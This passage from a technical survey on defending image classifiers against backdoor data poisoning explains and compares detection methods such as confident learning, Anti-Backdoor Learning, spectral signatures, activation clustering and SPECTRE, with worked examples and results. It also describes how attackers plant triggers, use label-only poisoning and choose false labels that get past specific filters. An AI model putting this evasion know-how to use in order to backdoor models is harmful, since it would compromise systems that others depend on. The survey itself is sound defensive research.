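Zhang and colleagues propose a method that selects examples by their positions in the network's feature spaces, one for each layer, rather than by loss. The method first keeps only the examples that belong to the largest group of their class in every layer examined. It then prefers examples whose nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer. The selected 1% was completely clean in 212 of 225 tests. Most of the other 13 tests used photographs of house numbers, which often show parts of neighbouring digits.

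To enlarge this small selection, the researchers give its images random wrong labels and train the model on them together with the remaining data. This disrupts the model's ability to classify ordinary images but leaves the link between trigger and target label mostly intact, so the examples with the highest loss are usually clean and can be added to the selection. On CIFAR-10, a set of 10,000 images built this way contained between zero and seven poisoned ones, depending on the attack, while a set of 25,000 contained up to 387.

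The CLIP-based method of Xu and colleagues can also supply a clean subset to defences that need one.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, select enough data to train the final model directly. Their score is entropy, which measures how unsure a model is:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy is about 0.75 when a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and about 0.11 when it gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Models tend to become confident about triggered examples early in training, so the method adds up each example's entropy over many passes and keeps the examples with the highest totals. It also retrains the uncertain examples on softened labels to keep the model unsure about them. Unlike Meta-Sift, it doesn't take an equal number from each class, which reduces the need to pick from the target class.

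The method kept about 55% of CIFAR-10. In four of eight attacks, the selection contained no poisoned images, and in the worst case it contained about 150, or 0.54% of the selection. A model trained on that selection gave the attacker's answer 5.71% of the time and was as accurate on clean images as a model trained on all the data. The same selection would be a poor source of trusted examples for a defence that one poisoned image can disable.

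*End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024) also found a trade-off between the size of the supposedly clean part of the data and its safety. The researchers varied this part from 50% to 90% of the data, and larger parts contained more poisoned examples. Even fewer than five poisoned examples noticeably raised attack success.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested eight attacks, none of which was label-only. An unaltered image of a truck labelled "deer" has no trigger for the model to learn quickly, so the model may stay unsure about it for a long time. The method could then select it as a useful clean example.

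## Scoring how well each label fits its example

A label-fit score measures how badly an example's label matches its content. The defender computes it for every training example and treats the highest-scoring ones as possibly poisoned. Some scores use a classifier's probabilities, and others use distances in a feature space. All of them depend on a model, and what that model has learned often matters more than the formula. If it has learned from the poisoned labels, the score can become useless or even rate poisoned examples as better fits than clean ones.

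### Loss and margin

The simplest score is the loss, −ln p(label). *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses p(label) itself, called self-confidence, and treats low values as suspicious. The two scores rank examples identically.

The loss ignores how the model spreads the rest of the probability. Suppose a model gives "deer" a probability of 0.10 for each of two photographs labelled "deer". For the first it gives "truck" 0.85, and for the second it gives all ten classes 0.10. The loss is 2.3 in both cases, but only the first photograph has an obviously better label. The margin separates them:

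margin = ln p(best other class) − ln p(label)

The margin is about 2.1 for the first photograph and 0 for the second. A positive margin means the model gives another class a higher score than the one on the label.

Both scores fail if the model has memorised the labels. A large network can memorise even wrong labels, and the loss on those examples then falls close to zero. One remedy is to score each example with a model that did not train on it, which gives out-of-sample probabilities. Another is to average the model's predictions over the whole of training, which includes early predictions made before the model memorised much.

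### Confident learning

Northcutt and colleagues developed confident learning to find ordinary labelling mistakes. They split the data into four parts, train a model on three, and use it to compute probabilities for the fourth. They repeat this for each part, so every example gets probabilities from a model that wasn't trained on it.

The method then sets a threshold for each class j:

tⱼ = the average of p(j) over all examples labelled j

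If three images carry the label "dog" and the model gives them "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the threshold for dogs is 0.8. An example counts as a probable member of class j if p(j) is at least tⱼ. If it meets several thresholds, the method picks the class with the highest probability. The example is a suspect if this class differs from its label.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for foxes and 0.8 for dogs, and a photograph labelled "fox" gets 0.10 for "fox" and 0.85 for "dog". It passes the dog threshold but not the fox threshold, so the method flags it as a probable dog.

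The thresholds account for a model being more confident about some classes than others. Suppose a model usually gives images labelled "truck" a truck probability of 0.95, but images labelled "cat" a cat probability of only 0.55. A photograph labelled "car" gets 0.60 for "truck" and 0.38 for "car". A rule that flags every example whose most likely class differs from its label would flag this photograph, but confident learning would not, because 0.60 is well below the usual probability for images labelled "truck". Confident learning would flag a photograph labelled "dog" that gets 0.60 for "cat", if its probability for "dog" is below the "dog" threshold.

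The method also counts the examples that are labelled i but probably belong to class j. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 ImageNet images of missiles were labelled "projectile". A backdoor that makes a model mistake dogs for cats might show up as an unusually large count of probable dogs labelled "cat". A large count does not prove an attack, though, since a missile is a projectile and an honest annotator could easily choose that label. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) treats the method's output as a list of candidates for people to review.

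Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds exactly the label errors. The probabilities can be inaccurate, as long as the inaccuracy does not push them across a threshold. The proof also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Annotators may label leopards "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but every leopard must have the same chance of being labeled "jaguar". An attacker who picks particular images to mislabel breaks this assumption.

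### Disagreement with the neighbours

A defender can also compare each image's label with the labels of its k nearest neighbours in feature space. Dey and Islam use this formula:

neighbour score = (number of the k neighbours with a different label) / k

Suppose k is 20 and a truck mislabelled "deer" has 18 neighbours labelled "truck", one labelled "car" and one labelled "deer". Its score is 19/20, or 0.95. With the correct label "truck", the score would be 2/20, or 0.10.

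In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) instead remove an example if its label is not the most common one among its k nearest neighbours. If poisoned examples lie close together, their shared label can be the most common one, which keeps them from being removed. The researchers therefore recommend making k more than twice the number of poisoned examples.

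The researchers tested the vote on a type of poisoning that has no trigger and makes a model misclassify one chosen image. The poisoned images have correct labels, but the attacker has altered them so that their features resemble those of another class. With k set to 5,000, the vote removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and only 0.6% of the clean ones. The features came from a network they had trained on clean data alone, which many defenders could not do.

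With k at 20, the neighbour score can take only 21 values, so many examples tie. In one of Dey and Islam's tests, 396 images had the maximum score of 1.0 and were ranked only by their order in the dataset. A larger k gives a finer ranking, but the best k was 200 for one attack and 50 for another, and a defender could not have worked out either value without knowing which labels were false.

### Distance to the class centres

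The centre of a class is the average of its members' features. Dey and Islam scale all features and centres to length 1, so that the product f · μ measures how similar an image's features f are to a centre μ. Their score is

centre score = maxₖ (f · μₖ) − f · μ(label)

Suppose an image of a truck has a similarity of 0.80 to the truck centre, 0.45 to the deer centre, and lower similarities to every other centre. If its label is "deer", its score is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35. If its label is "truck", its score is 0, because no other centre is closer. About 92% of the images in Dey and Islam's tests scored exactly 0.

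The comparison with other classes matters because a deer photographed from an odd angle may be far from the deer centre but even farther from every other centre, so its label still fits best. Peri and colleagues tested a filter that ignored the other classes and removed the 1% of images in each class that were farthest from their assigned class's centre. It caught 395 of the 800 poisoned images.

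The defender has to compute the centres from labels that may be false. If many trucks are labelled "deer", they pull the deer centre towards themselves and look less out of place. Dey and Islam therefore also tried a trimmed version, which computes each centre, drops the 20% of the class farthest from it and recomputes it from the rest.

### When low loss is the warning sign

A poisoned example can get a low loss instead of a high one if the scoring model learned from the poisoned data. Under a clean model, the truck with a small square and the label "bird" had a loss of about 6.9. A model that has learned to link the square with birds might give "bird" a probability of 0.99. The loss would then be only 0.01, which is lower than the loss of many ordinary photographs.

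In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly this happens. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and recorded the average loss on poisoned and clean images during training. The loss on the poisoned images fell much faster in every case. In six of the nine attacks, it was almost zero after two passes through the data. It fell faster with stronger attacks and with more poisoned images.

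The researchers say this happens because the trigger alone predicts the label of every poisoned image, while clean photographs include difficult cases that take many passes to learn.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li and colleagues tested the filter this suggests, which deletes the examples with the lowest loss early in training, and found that it works poorly. Of the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss after 20 passes through the training data, only 26% were poisoned, compared with 10% for a random choice. By then the model had also learned many clean images well, and their losses overlapped with those of the poisoned images.

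The researchers' method, also called Anti-Backdoor Learning, widens the gap by changing what the model minimises during the first 20 passes:

early training loss = sign(L − 0.5) × L

Here, L is the ordinary loss of an example, and the sign is +1 if L is above 0.5 and −1 if it is below. Training lowers a loss of 0.7 as usual but pushes a loss of 0.4 back up. This keeps the loss of clean images from settling much below 0.5. The poisoned images are so easy to learn that their loss drops below this level anyway, which makes them easier to pick out.

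| Dataset | Poison among the 1% with the lowest loss, ordinary training | With the changed loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 89% | 100% |
| Part of ImageNet | 21% | 100% |

All these results are for the attack of Gu and colleagues, with 10% of the data poisoned.

On CIFAR-10, 1% of the data is 500 images, so even if every selected image were poisoned, 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images would remain. When the researchers deleted the 500 selected images and trained a new model, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time.

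They therefore use the 500 images to make the model unlearn the trigger. In the last 20 of 100 passes, training minimises

average loss on the other examples − average loss on the isolated examples

The minus sign means training raises the loss on the isolated images. The easiest way to do this is to break the link between the trigger and the target label, which also makes the poisoned images still in the data ineffective. Attack success fell to 3.0%, and accuracy on clean images was 86.1%, compared with 85.4% for the undefended model.

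Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced average attack success from 97.7% to 7.7%. It almost completely stopped two correct-label attacks, since it relies on how easy the trigger is to learn rather than on a wrong label. It did worse against triggers that blend into the whole image or vary between images, and the most resistant attack still succeeded 29.8% of the time. The method isolates 1% of the data even if none of it is poisoned, but on clean data this reduced accuracy only from 89.1% to 88.4%.

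None of the ten attacks was label-only. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might design poison whose loss stays high, but they did not test this.

### How to avoid reading the score backwards

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) treats low loss as a sign that an example is clean, while Anti-Backdoor Learning treats it as a sign of poisoning by the same attack. The 2022 method first trains the feature-extraction layers without labels, so the features cannot link the trigger to the target label. It then trains with the labels and keeps the lowest-loss examples as trustworthy. Both interpretations of low loss are correct because the two methods train their models differently.

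A defender should therefore check whether the scoring model has trained on the suspect labels before deciding which end of the ranking is suspicious. If it hasn't, a high loss is the warning sign. If it has, and the images may contain triggers, an unusually low loss early in training is more suspicious.

Out-of-sample probabilities do not solve this problem, because the model that produces them has trained on other examples with the same trigger, even though it has not seen the example being scored. Suppose a dataset contains 100 poisoned images and the defender splits it into four parts, as in confident learning. Each model then trains on about 75 poisoned images, roughly the number Turner and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. That model could give a held-out poisoned image a very low loss.

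Label-only poisoning is different because it gives the model no trigger to learn quickly. Dey and Islam trained a model on data with 1,500 false labels and used its loss to look for them. Treating high loss as suspicious gave an AUROC of 0.757 for a dog-to-cat attack, whereas treating low loss as suspicious would have given 0.243, far worse than chance.

It is safest to score the labels with a model that was not trained on them, because a false label then raises the loss whether or not the image has a trigger. A defender without such a model can record the loss from the first training pass onwards and inspect the images with the lowest and highest losses. The same odd patch in many low-loss images would suggest a trigger, while the same wrong label on many high-loss images would suggest label-only poisoning.

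### Changing only the feature space

Neighbour and centre scores can fail for the same reason as the loss, since their features may come from a model that learned the false labels. Dey and Islam tested how much this matters by keeping the scoring methods and labels fixed and changing only where the features came from.

Dey and Islam used FLIP, the label-only attack of Jha and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 false labels, or 3% of the total. FLIP had already worked on three image collections and four network designs, including when the attacker had limited knowledge of the victim's network and training settings. The resulting models classified 94.7% of triggered dogs as cats in one attack and 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer in another.

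The table shows how well the neighbour score found the false labels in the dog-to-cat attack. A random ranking would have an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC of about 0.03.

| Source of the features | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 | 0.05 |
| DINOv2, a frozen encoder trained without labels | 0.967 | 0.35 |
| A model of the first design, trained on clean labels | 0.995 | 0.86 |

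The poisoned model's features were almost useless for detecting the false labels. Training on those labels had moved the relabelled dogs close to the cats in feature space, so their neighbours were also labelled "cat" and the false labels looked normal. DINOv2 was trained without the labels, so its features still placed most of these dogs among other dogs.

For the third row, the researchers trained the same ordinary classifier design on clean labels, and it did best of all. The false labels must therefore have caused the problem, rather than the features of ordinary classifiers being bad for finding wrong labels in general. This model is only a control, because a defender who had clean labels for the whole dataset would not need to check them.

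The centre score followed the same pattern. In the dog-to-cat attack, its AUROC was 0.511 on the poisoned model's features and 0.951 on DINOv2's.

The poisoned model's loss was more informative than its features, although both came from the same network. The loss had an AUROC of 0.757 for dog-to-cat and 0.893 for truck-to-deer, probably because the model did not fit all the false labels perfectly and some of them kept a slightly higher loss. The evidence was weak, however. The AUPRC for dog-to-cat was only 0.10, and using the margin instead of the loss made almost no difference.

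Once the features came from DINOv2, the choice of score mattered too, particularly at the top of the ranking.

| Score on DINOv2 features, dog-to-cat | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 0.967 | 0.35 |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.35 |
| Centre | 0.951 | 0.67 |
| Centre, trimmed | 0.951 | 0.73 |

The neighbour score had the highest AUROC, but the trimmed centre score had about twice its AUPRC. A defender deletes examples from the top of the ranking, so the difference in AUPRC matters more, though neither measure reliably predicts how safe the retrained model will be.

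Checking labels this way takes little time. Running all 50,000 images through the encoder took less than five minutes, or about 8% of the time needed to train the classifier once. The defender can reuse the resulting features for every later check.

### How far the comparison extends

Dey and Islam tested only one dataset, one classifier design and one number of false labels. Their results also come from a single trigger, a faint wave pattern over the whole image. They also tried a small corner patch, but the attack succeeded only 32.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original work, which used a patch in all four corners.

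DINOv2 was also well suited to the task. It learned from web images similar to those in CIFAR-10, and a simple classifier that compares each image's DINOv2 features with those of labelled neighbours is 96.3% accurate on this dataset. The encoder may not group medical scans, satellite photographs or images of factory parts nearly as well. The researchers did not test such data, so their results do not show how much of the improvement would carry over.

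A frozen encoder helps only with scores that compare an example with its label. Filters that look for an unusual group within a class, such as activation clustering, can do worse with a frozen encoder because the poisoned model creates that group.

### How the scores do on ordinary mistakes

Label-fit scores have been tested for longer on ordinary label errors than on backdoors. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many of these scores in 17 tests on images and tables of data. In each test, they flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels and measured the share of wrong labels missed. If 20% of the labels were wrong, flagging examples at random would miss 80% of them.

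The table compares three of the methods. The first uses the loss at the end of training. The second averages the model's probabilities over all passes and then computes the margin. The third is the standard version of confident learning, which uses out-of-sample probabilities.

| Data and type of error | Wrong labels | Missed by final loss | Missed by averaged margin | Missed by confident learning |
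|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random wrong class | 20% | 9.0% | 7.2% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, each class mistaken for one other | 20% | 13.3% | 6.1% | 23.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, real mistakes | 9% | 33.9% | 23.4% | 52.5% |
| Clothing1M, real mistakes | 38% | 32.3% | 28.4% | 41.6% |
| Food-101N, real mistakes | 19% | 43.8% | 35.1% | 66.3% |

The averaged margin was the most reliable method overall, though others beat it in some tests. Its advantage over the loss was largest when the errors always confused the same pairs of classes. On CIFAR-100, it missed 17.7% of these errors, while the final loss missed 49.3%. The margin suits this type of error because it compares the label with the highest-scoring other class.

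Confident learning did worse than the simpler methods in most tests. Part of the difference comes from fixing the number of flags, which confident learning normally calculates. But when the researchers used its calculated number on CIFAR-10 with random label errors, it still missed 24.5% of the errors, while the averaged margin missed 14.1% with the same number of flags.

Out-of-sample scoring also often failed to help. Pickler and colleagues averaged the margin itself over all passes on CIFAR-10 and missed 8.3% of the paired errors with a single model, but 18.7% with out-of-sample models. They suggest this is because each out-of-sample model learns from less data, and because scores from different models may not be comparable.

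All the methods missed more of the real mistakes in CIFAR-10N and Food-101N than of the random errors in CIFAR-10. The benchmark excluded methods that rely on outside encoders and neighbour scores computed from their features, so it does not show how Dey and Islam's best scores would compare.

### Why planted labels differ from random errors

A score that does well in this benchmark may still do badly against a backdoor, because poison is usually much rarer than the errors in these tests, so false alarms matter more. On CIFAR-10 with 20% random errors, the averaged margin flagged about 1.8% of the correctly labelled images. At that rate, a dataset of 50,000 images with 100 poisoned would produce about 900 false alarms.

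A trigger also changes when the model learns the wrong labels. Random errors share no pattern, so the model has to memorise them one at a time, usually late in training. Averaging over all passes works for these errors because the model's early predictions disagree with the wrong labels. But triggered images share a pattern that the model may learn within two passes. After that, its predictions agree with the false labels, so including more passes in the average makes those labels look more correct. The benchmark's most reliable method could therefore rank triggered poison among the safest examples.

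Label-only poison has no visible pattern, but the false labels are concentrated. In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 of the 1,500 changed labels belonged to dogs, and 1,499 of the 1,500 were changed to "cat". About 28% of all dogs therefore had false labels, nearly all of them "cat". If these dogs were spread evenly among the others, a dog labelled "cat" would share that label with about 28% of its dog neighbours, which would lower its neighbour score from 1 to about 0.72. A correctly labelled dog would score about 0.28. If the same number of errors were random and spread over all classes, the two scores would be close to 1 and 0.03, which are much easier to tell apart.

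An attacker can also choose false labels that a particular score will miss. Dey and Islam simulated an attacker who knew the encoder and the scoring formula and used only false labels with low centre scores. In the dog-to-cat attack, the centre score then found 1.4% of the false labels, while the neighbour score found 58.5% of them. The neighbour score was also harder to evade directly. At the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could get 579 false labels past the centre score but only five past the neighbour score.

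## Filters that look for an unusual group within a class

A defender can also find poison by looking for an unusual group of images within a class, without checking whether any label is wrong. Suppose the training data contains trucks stamped with a small square and labelled "bird". A model that has learned this trigger classifies both the trucks and the real birds as "bird", but it uses features such as wings and a beak for the birds and the square for the trucks. The trucks can therefore form a separate group in feature space among the images labelled "bird".

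These filters need a model trained on the poisoned data, because the training creates the group. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argue in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training strengthens the signal from the trigger, since the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. Their filter could not detect the poison when they ran it on the raw images. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) found in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that their method had an F1 score of 16% on raw images of handwritten digits and almost 100% on a trained network's features.

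A frozen encoder helps greatly when checking labels but can make these filters fail. In the dog-to-cat attack, Dey and Islam split the images labelled "cat" into two groups and measured how well the split picked out the relabelled dogs. The AUROC was 0.903 with the poisoned model's features and 0.122 with features from DINOv2, a frozen encoder. The relabelled dogs may have formed a separate, tight group in the poisoned model's features, which would also explain why the neighbour score failed on those features.

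The training images in this label-only attack never contain the trigger, so the unusual group probably comes from something else the model learned from the false labels. Dey and Islam, however, say the poisoned model creates the group because it has learned the trigger.

### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran and colleagues looks for the direction in feature space along which a class is most spread out. If the class contains a distant group of poisoned images, this direction should point towards them. The procedure is:

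1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take all the images with one label and record their features from a late layer of the network.
3. Centre the features by subtracting their average, μ, from each image's features, f.
4. Find the direction v, of length 1, along which the centred features are most spread out. This is called the top singular vector.
5. Give each image the score ((f − μ) · v)², the square of its distance from the average along v.
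6. Delete the images with the highest scores. The number to delete is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new model on the remaining data.

For example, suppose five images have the label "bird" and the network represents each with two features. Four are birds and one is a truck with the trigger. The five images have an average feature vector of (2, 0).

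| Image | Features | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird 1 | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
| Bird 2 | (0, −1) | (−2, −1) | 4 |
| Bird 3 | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Bird 4 | (2, −1) | (0, −1) | 0 |
| Truck | (6, 0) | (4, 0) | 16 |

After centring, the squares of the first numbers add up to 24 and the squares of the second numbers add up to 4. The products of the two numbers add up to 0, so no slanted direction has more spread than the horizontal one. Therefore v is (1, 0), and the score is the square of the first centred number. The truck has by far the highest score.

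Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the poison is far enough from the clean images. Let ε be the poison's share of the class, which must be below one half, and let σ² be the largest variance of either group in any direction. The method separates nearly all the poison if

(distance between the two groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The averages must be at least 7.7σ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned and at least 24.5σ apart if 1% is, so rarer poison has to be more unusual to meet the condition. The condition is stricter than necessary because the researchers did not try to find the smallest constant that would work.

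In the main experiments, the researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, using single pixels and small shapes as triggers. The filter left at most 57 of the 250 poisoned images and at most 7 of the 500. After retraining, the attacks succeeded about as rarely as on a model trained on clean data. The filter also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class, which made the clean images more varied.

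Researchers have since used the method on more than centrally stored images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough for a 100% attack success rate. In *SCRUB-FL* (2026), several participants train a shared model without pooling their data, and each uses the method to find suspicious examples in its own share.

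### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues divide each class into two groups and judge whether one of them is poison. They train a model on all the data, record the outputs of its last hidden layer and reduce them to ten numbers per image. They then split each class with k-means, which places two centres, assigns every image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

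K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class. The researchers therefore propose three ways to judge the result:

- Compare the sizes of the groups. Poison should form a small group, while a clean class should split more evenly.
- Compute the silhouette score, which is high when images are much closer to their own group than to the other one.
- Train a new model without one of the groups and use it to classify that group. Divide the number of images that get the label they carry by the number that get the most common other label. A result below 1 suggests poison.

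Suppose the small group contains 100 images labelled "bird", and the new model classifies 5 of them as birds and 90 as trucks. The ratio is 5/90, or about 0.06, which suggests that the images are trucks with false labels.

The table shows the results for ten classes of handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, each tested with and without poison.

| Measure | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
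|---|---|---|
| Share of images in the smaller group | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Ratio after retraining | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315 |

Only the retraining test separated the two columns by a wide margin, but it is also the slowest and works by checking labels.

The split itself was almost perfect in these experiments. For the film reviews, the attacker had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative, and clustering found every one of them. Clustering also worked when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and took the poison from three other digits.

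These tests were fairly easy, however, because at least 9% of the target class was poisoned. Guo and colleagues note that images poisoned with subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel in a CIFAR-10 image, may not separate clearly from clean ones in feature space.

A newer defence, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), uses a similar split to recover clean images. It trains a model to rely heavily on the trigger, then uses that model to isolate suspicious data. This also catches many clean images from the target class, so the method divides the suspicious data into two groups and keeps the one with the higher loss.

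### When the poison is no longer a minority

Both methods assume that poison makes up a small part of the class. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested larger shares of poison by stamping a small square on CIFAR-10 images from nine classes and giving them the label of the tenth. The clustering filter flagged the smaller group only if it contained at most 35% of the class.

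| Poison in the whole dataset | Poison in the target class | AUROC of spectral signatures | Poison caught by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% |

Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 adds 5,000 images to a class that already has 5,000, so the smaller group can easily exceed the 35% limit. In this test, the clustering filter flagged nothing, and the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time.

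Spectral signatures becomes less effective as the poisoned fraction ε of a class rises towards 50%, because the method centres the data on the class average. If the averages of the clean and poisoned images are a distance Δ apart, the class average is εΔ from the clean average and (1 − ε)Δ from the poisoned one. With 9% poison, these distances are 0.09Δ and 0.91Δ, so the poisoned images have much higher scores. With 50% poison, both are 0.5Δ, and the scores do not separate the two groups.

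Many experiments, including those on Anti-Backdoor Learning, use a 10% poisoning rate, which an attacker may not be able to reach in a real dataset. A filter's failure at this rate may be weak evidence of how it handles rarer poison.

Tamang also combined the two methods by averaging an image's spectral rank with its clustering flag. On chest X-rays, the combined score had an AUROC of at least 0.996 at all three poisoning rates. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, it was no better than spectral signatures alone, because the clustering flag was zero for every image.

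Clean data can also set off the clustering filter. In two of five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images. Tamang does not explain these false alarms, but they equal about 35% and 30% of a 5,000-image class. In each run, one clean class may have split unevenly enough to pass the size limit, as some did in Chen and colleagues' tests.

### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures can also fail when the clean images vary a lot in a direction unrelated to the trigger. In the example above, suppose the birds' second feature is 3 or −3 instead of 1 or −1. The squares of the second numbers now add up to 36, more than the 24 for the first, so the top direction becomes vertical. Every bird then scores 9 and the truck scores 0, so the filter would delete all the birds before the truck.

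Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that this problem is common with real images. Their method rescales the features so that the clean images are equally spread in every direction, which makes a small unusual group easier to see. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Keep only the k directions with the most spread. The network in their tests used 4,096 features, but each class had only 5,000 clean images, too few to estimate how so many features vary together.
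2. Estimate the average and covariance of the clean images. The covariance describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. SPECTRE uses robust estimators, which are designed to stay accurate when a small share of the data is false.
3. Subtract the estimated average and rescale the features so that the clean images have a variance of about 1 in every direction. This is called whitening.
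4. Score the images and delete the highest-scoring ones, again 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned images.

In the example, the four birds have an average of (1, 0) and standard deviations of 1 and 3. Whitening moves them to (±1, ±1) and the truck to (5, 0). The squared distance from the centre is 2 for each bird and 25 for the truck, so the truck now stands out.

A defender could use this squared distance as the score, or use only the distance along the direction with the most spread. Hayase and colleagues found that each can fail, and chose a score that lies between them:

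score = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Here, h is an image's whitened features, Σ is the covariance of all the whitened data, and ‖Σ‖ is the variance in the direction with the most spread. I is the covariance expected if every image were clean, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the numbers on Q's diagonal. Q gives more weight to directions with more spread than clean data should have. All directions count equally when α is 0, but only the direction with the most spread counts when α is very large. The researchers use α = 4.

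They choose k by trying many values and keeping the one that gives the highest average score after a trial deletion. Running the same calculation on every class also identifies the target class. It did so correctly in every test where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time without a defense.

The table shows attack success with a single-pixel trigger, after each filter and retraining.

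| Poisoned images added | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures made the attack stronger because the filter deleted clean images and left the poisoned ones in place. The comparison is somewhat unfair to clustering because, although the researchers specified which group to delete from, they picked a fixed number of images from that group at random.

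In this test, the researchers used the true amount of poison to decide how many images each filter deleted. This gave all three filters an advantage, because a real defender would have to guess that amount. A defender who expects 100 poisoned images when there are 500 would delete 150 images from the target class and leave at least 350 poisoned images behind.

SPECTRE had mixed results against label-only poisoning. Dey and Islam used it to delete the most suspicious fifth of every class, which also removed many clean images. The truck-to-deer attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 1.0%, but the dog-to-cat attack's fell only from 94.7% to 51.3%.

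### Groups that do not help each other

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, look for groups without using feature space. They expect that training on poisoned images will not improve a model's classification of clean ones, or vice versa.

A set of examples T is incompatible with another set S if including T in the training data does not lower a model's average error on S. To test this, one model is trained on a random part of S, such as half, and another on a random part of S and T combined, and the error of each is measured on all of S. The researchers prove that if every part of the clean data and every part of the poisoned data are incompatible with each other, the subset that is easiest to learn from a sample of itself contains only one kind of data.

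Checking every subset would be impossible, so the method narrows the data down in small steps. It trains a model on a random part of the data, computes the loss of every example, and keeps those with the lowest loss. It then trains the model further on some of these examples, scores the whole dataset again, and keeps a slightly smaller share. The subset left at the end should be entirely clean or entirely poisoned. The method sets it aside and starts again with the rest of the data.

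The method then trains one model on each subset and uses a weighted vote to decide which subsets are clean. A model votes for another subset if it predicts the given label for more than half of the examples in that subset, and its vote is weighted in proportion to the number of examples it trained on.

Suppose there are two clean subsets of 400 and 350 images and a poisoned one of 250, and each model's vote is weighted by the size of the subset it was trained on. The models trained on the clean subsets vote for both clean subsets, so each gets 750 of the 1,000 votes. The poisoned subset gets only the 250 votes of its own model, so the method deletes it. The method requires most of the data to be clean, but the defender does not need to know how much is poisoned.

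Jin and colleagues' defence reduced attack success below 1% in 134 of 165 tests. It succeeded in 22 of 24 tests against standard wrong-label attacks on CIFAR-10, while the best of three other defences, which included spectral signatures and activation clustering, succeeded in 5. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was about 91%, compared with 93% for a model trained on unpoisoned data.

The method was weaker against larger triggers, such as an eight-by-eight picture of a peace sign, where it succeeded in 12 of 24 tests. It also did worse with more poison, succeeding in 50 of 55 tests when the attacker poisoned 5% of a class but in 36 of 55 at 20%.

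### Telling a trigger from an ordinary feature

All these methods assume something about how poisoned data differs from clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that every defence must make such an assumption, because a trigger can be just another feature of the data.

In one supporting example, they pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. The trained model tended to classify other images containing a hat as cats. An ordinary training set could plausibly include some cats wearing hats, so nothing in the images or labels proves that an attacker was involved.

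A trigger can exist without an attacker. A model trained on ordinary ImageNet data can mistake other objects for a tennis ball if someone adds a tennis ball to the picture. On CIFAR-10, adding antlers makes a model more likely to predict "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that the silhouette score used in activation clustering could not distinguish clean sets from sets containing triggers found in unpoisoned models.

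This argument leaves detection possible, but it means a filter is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all assume that clean and poisoned examples lie apart in feature space. Attackers can weaken that separation by designing their poison with these filters in mind.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define strength by how much one more example of a feature helps the model classify others that have it. Let g(k) be the model's average confidence in the labels of examples with the feature, when the training set contains exactly k other such examples. Then

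strength(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

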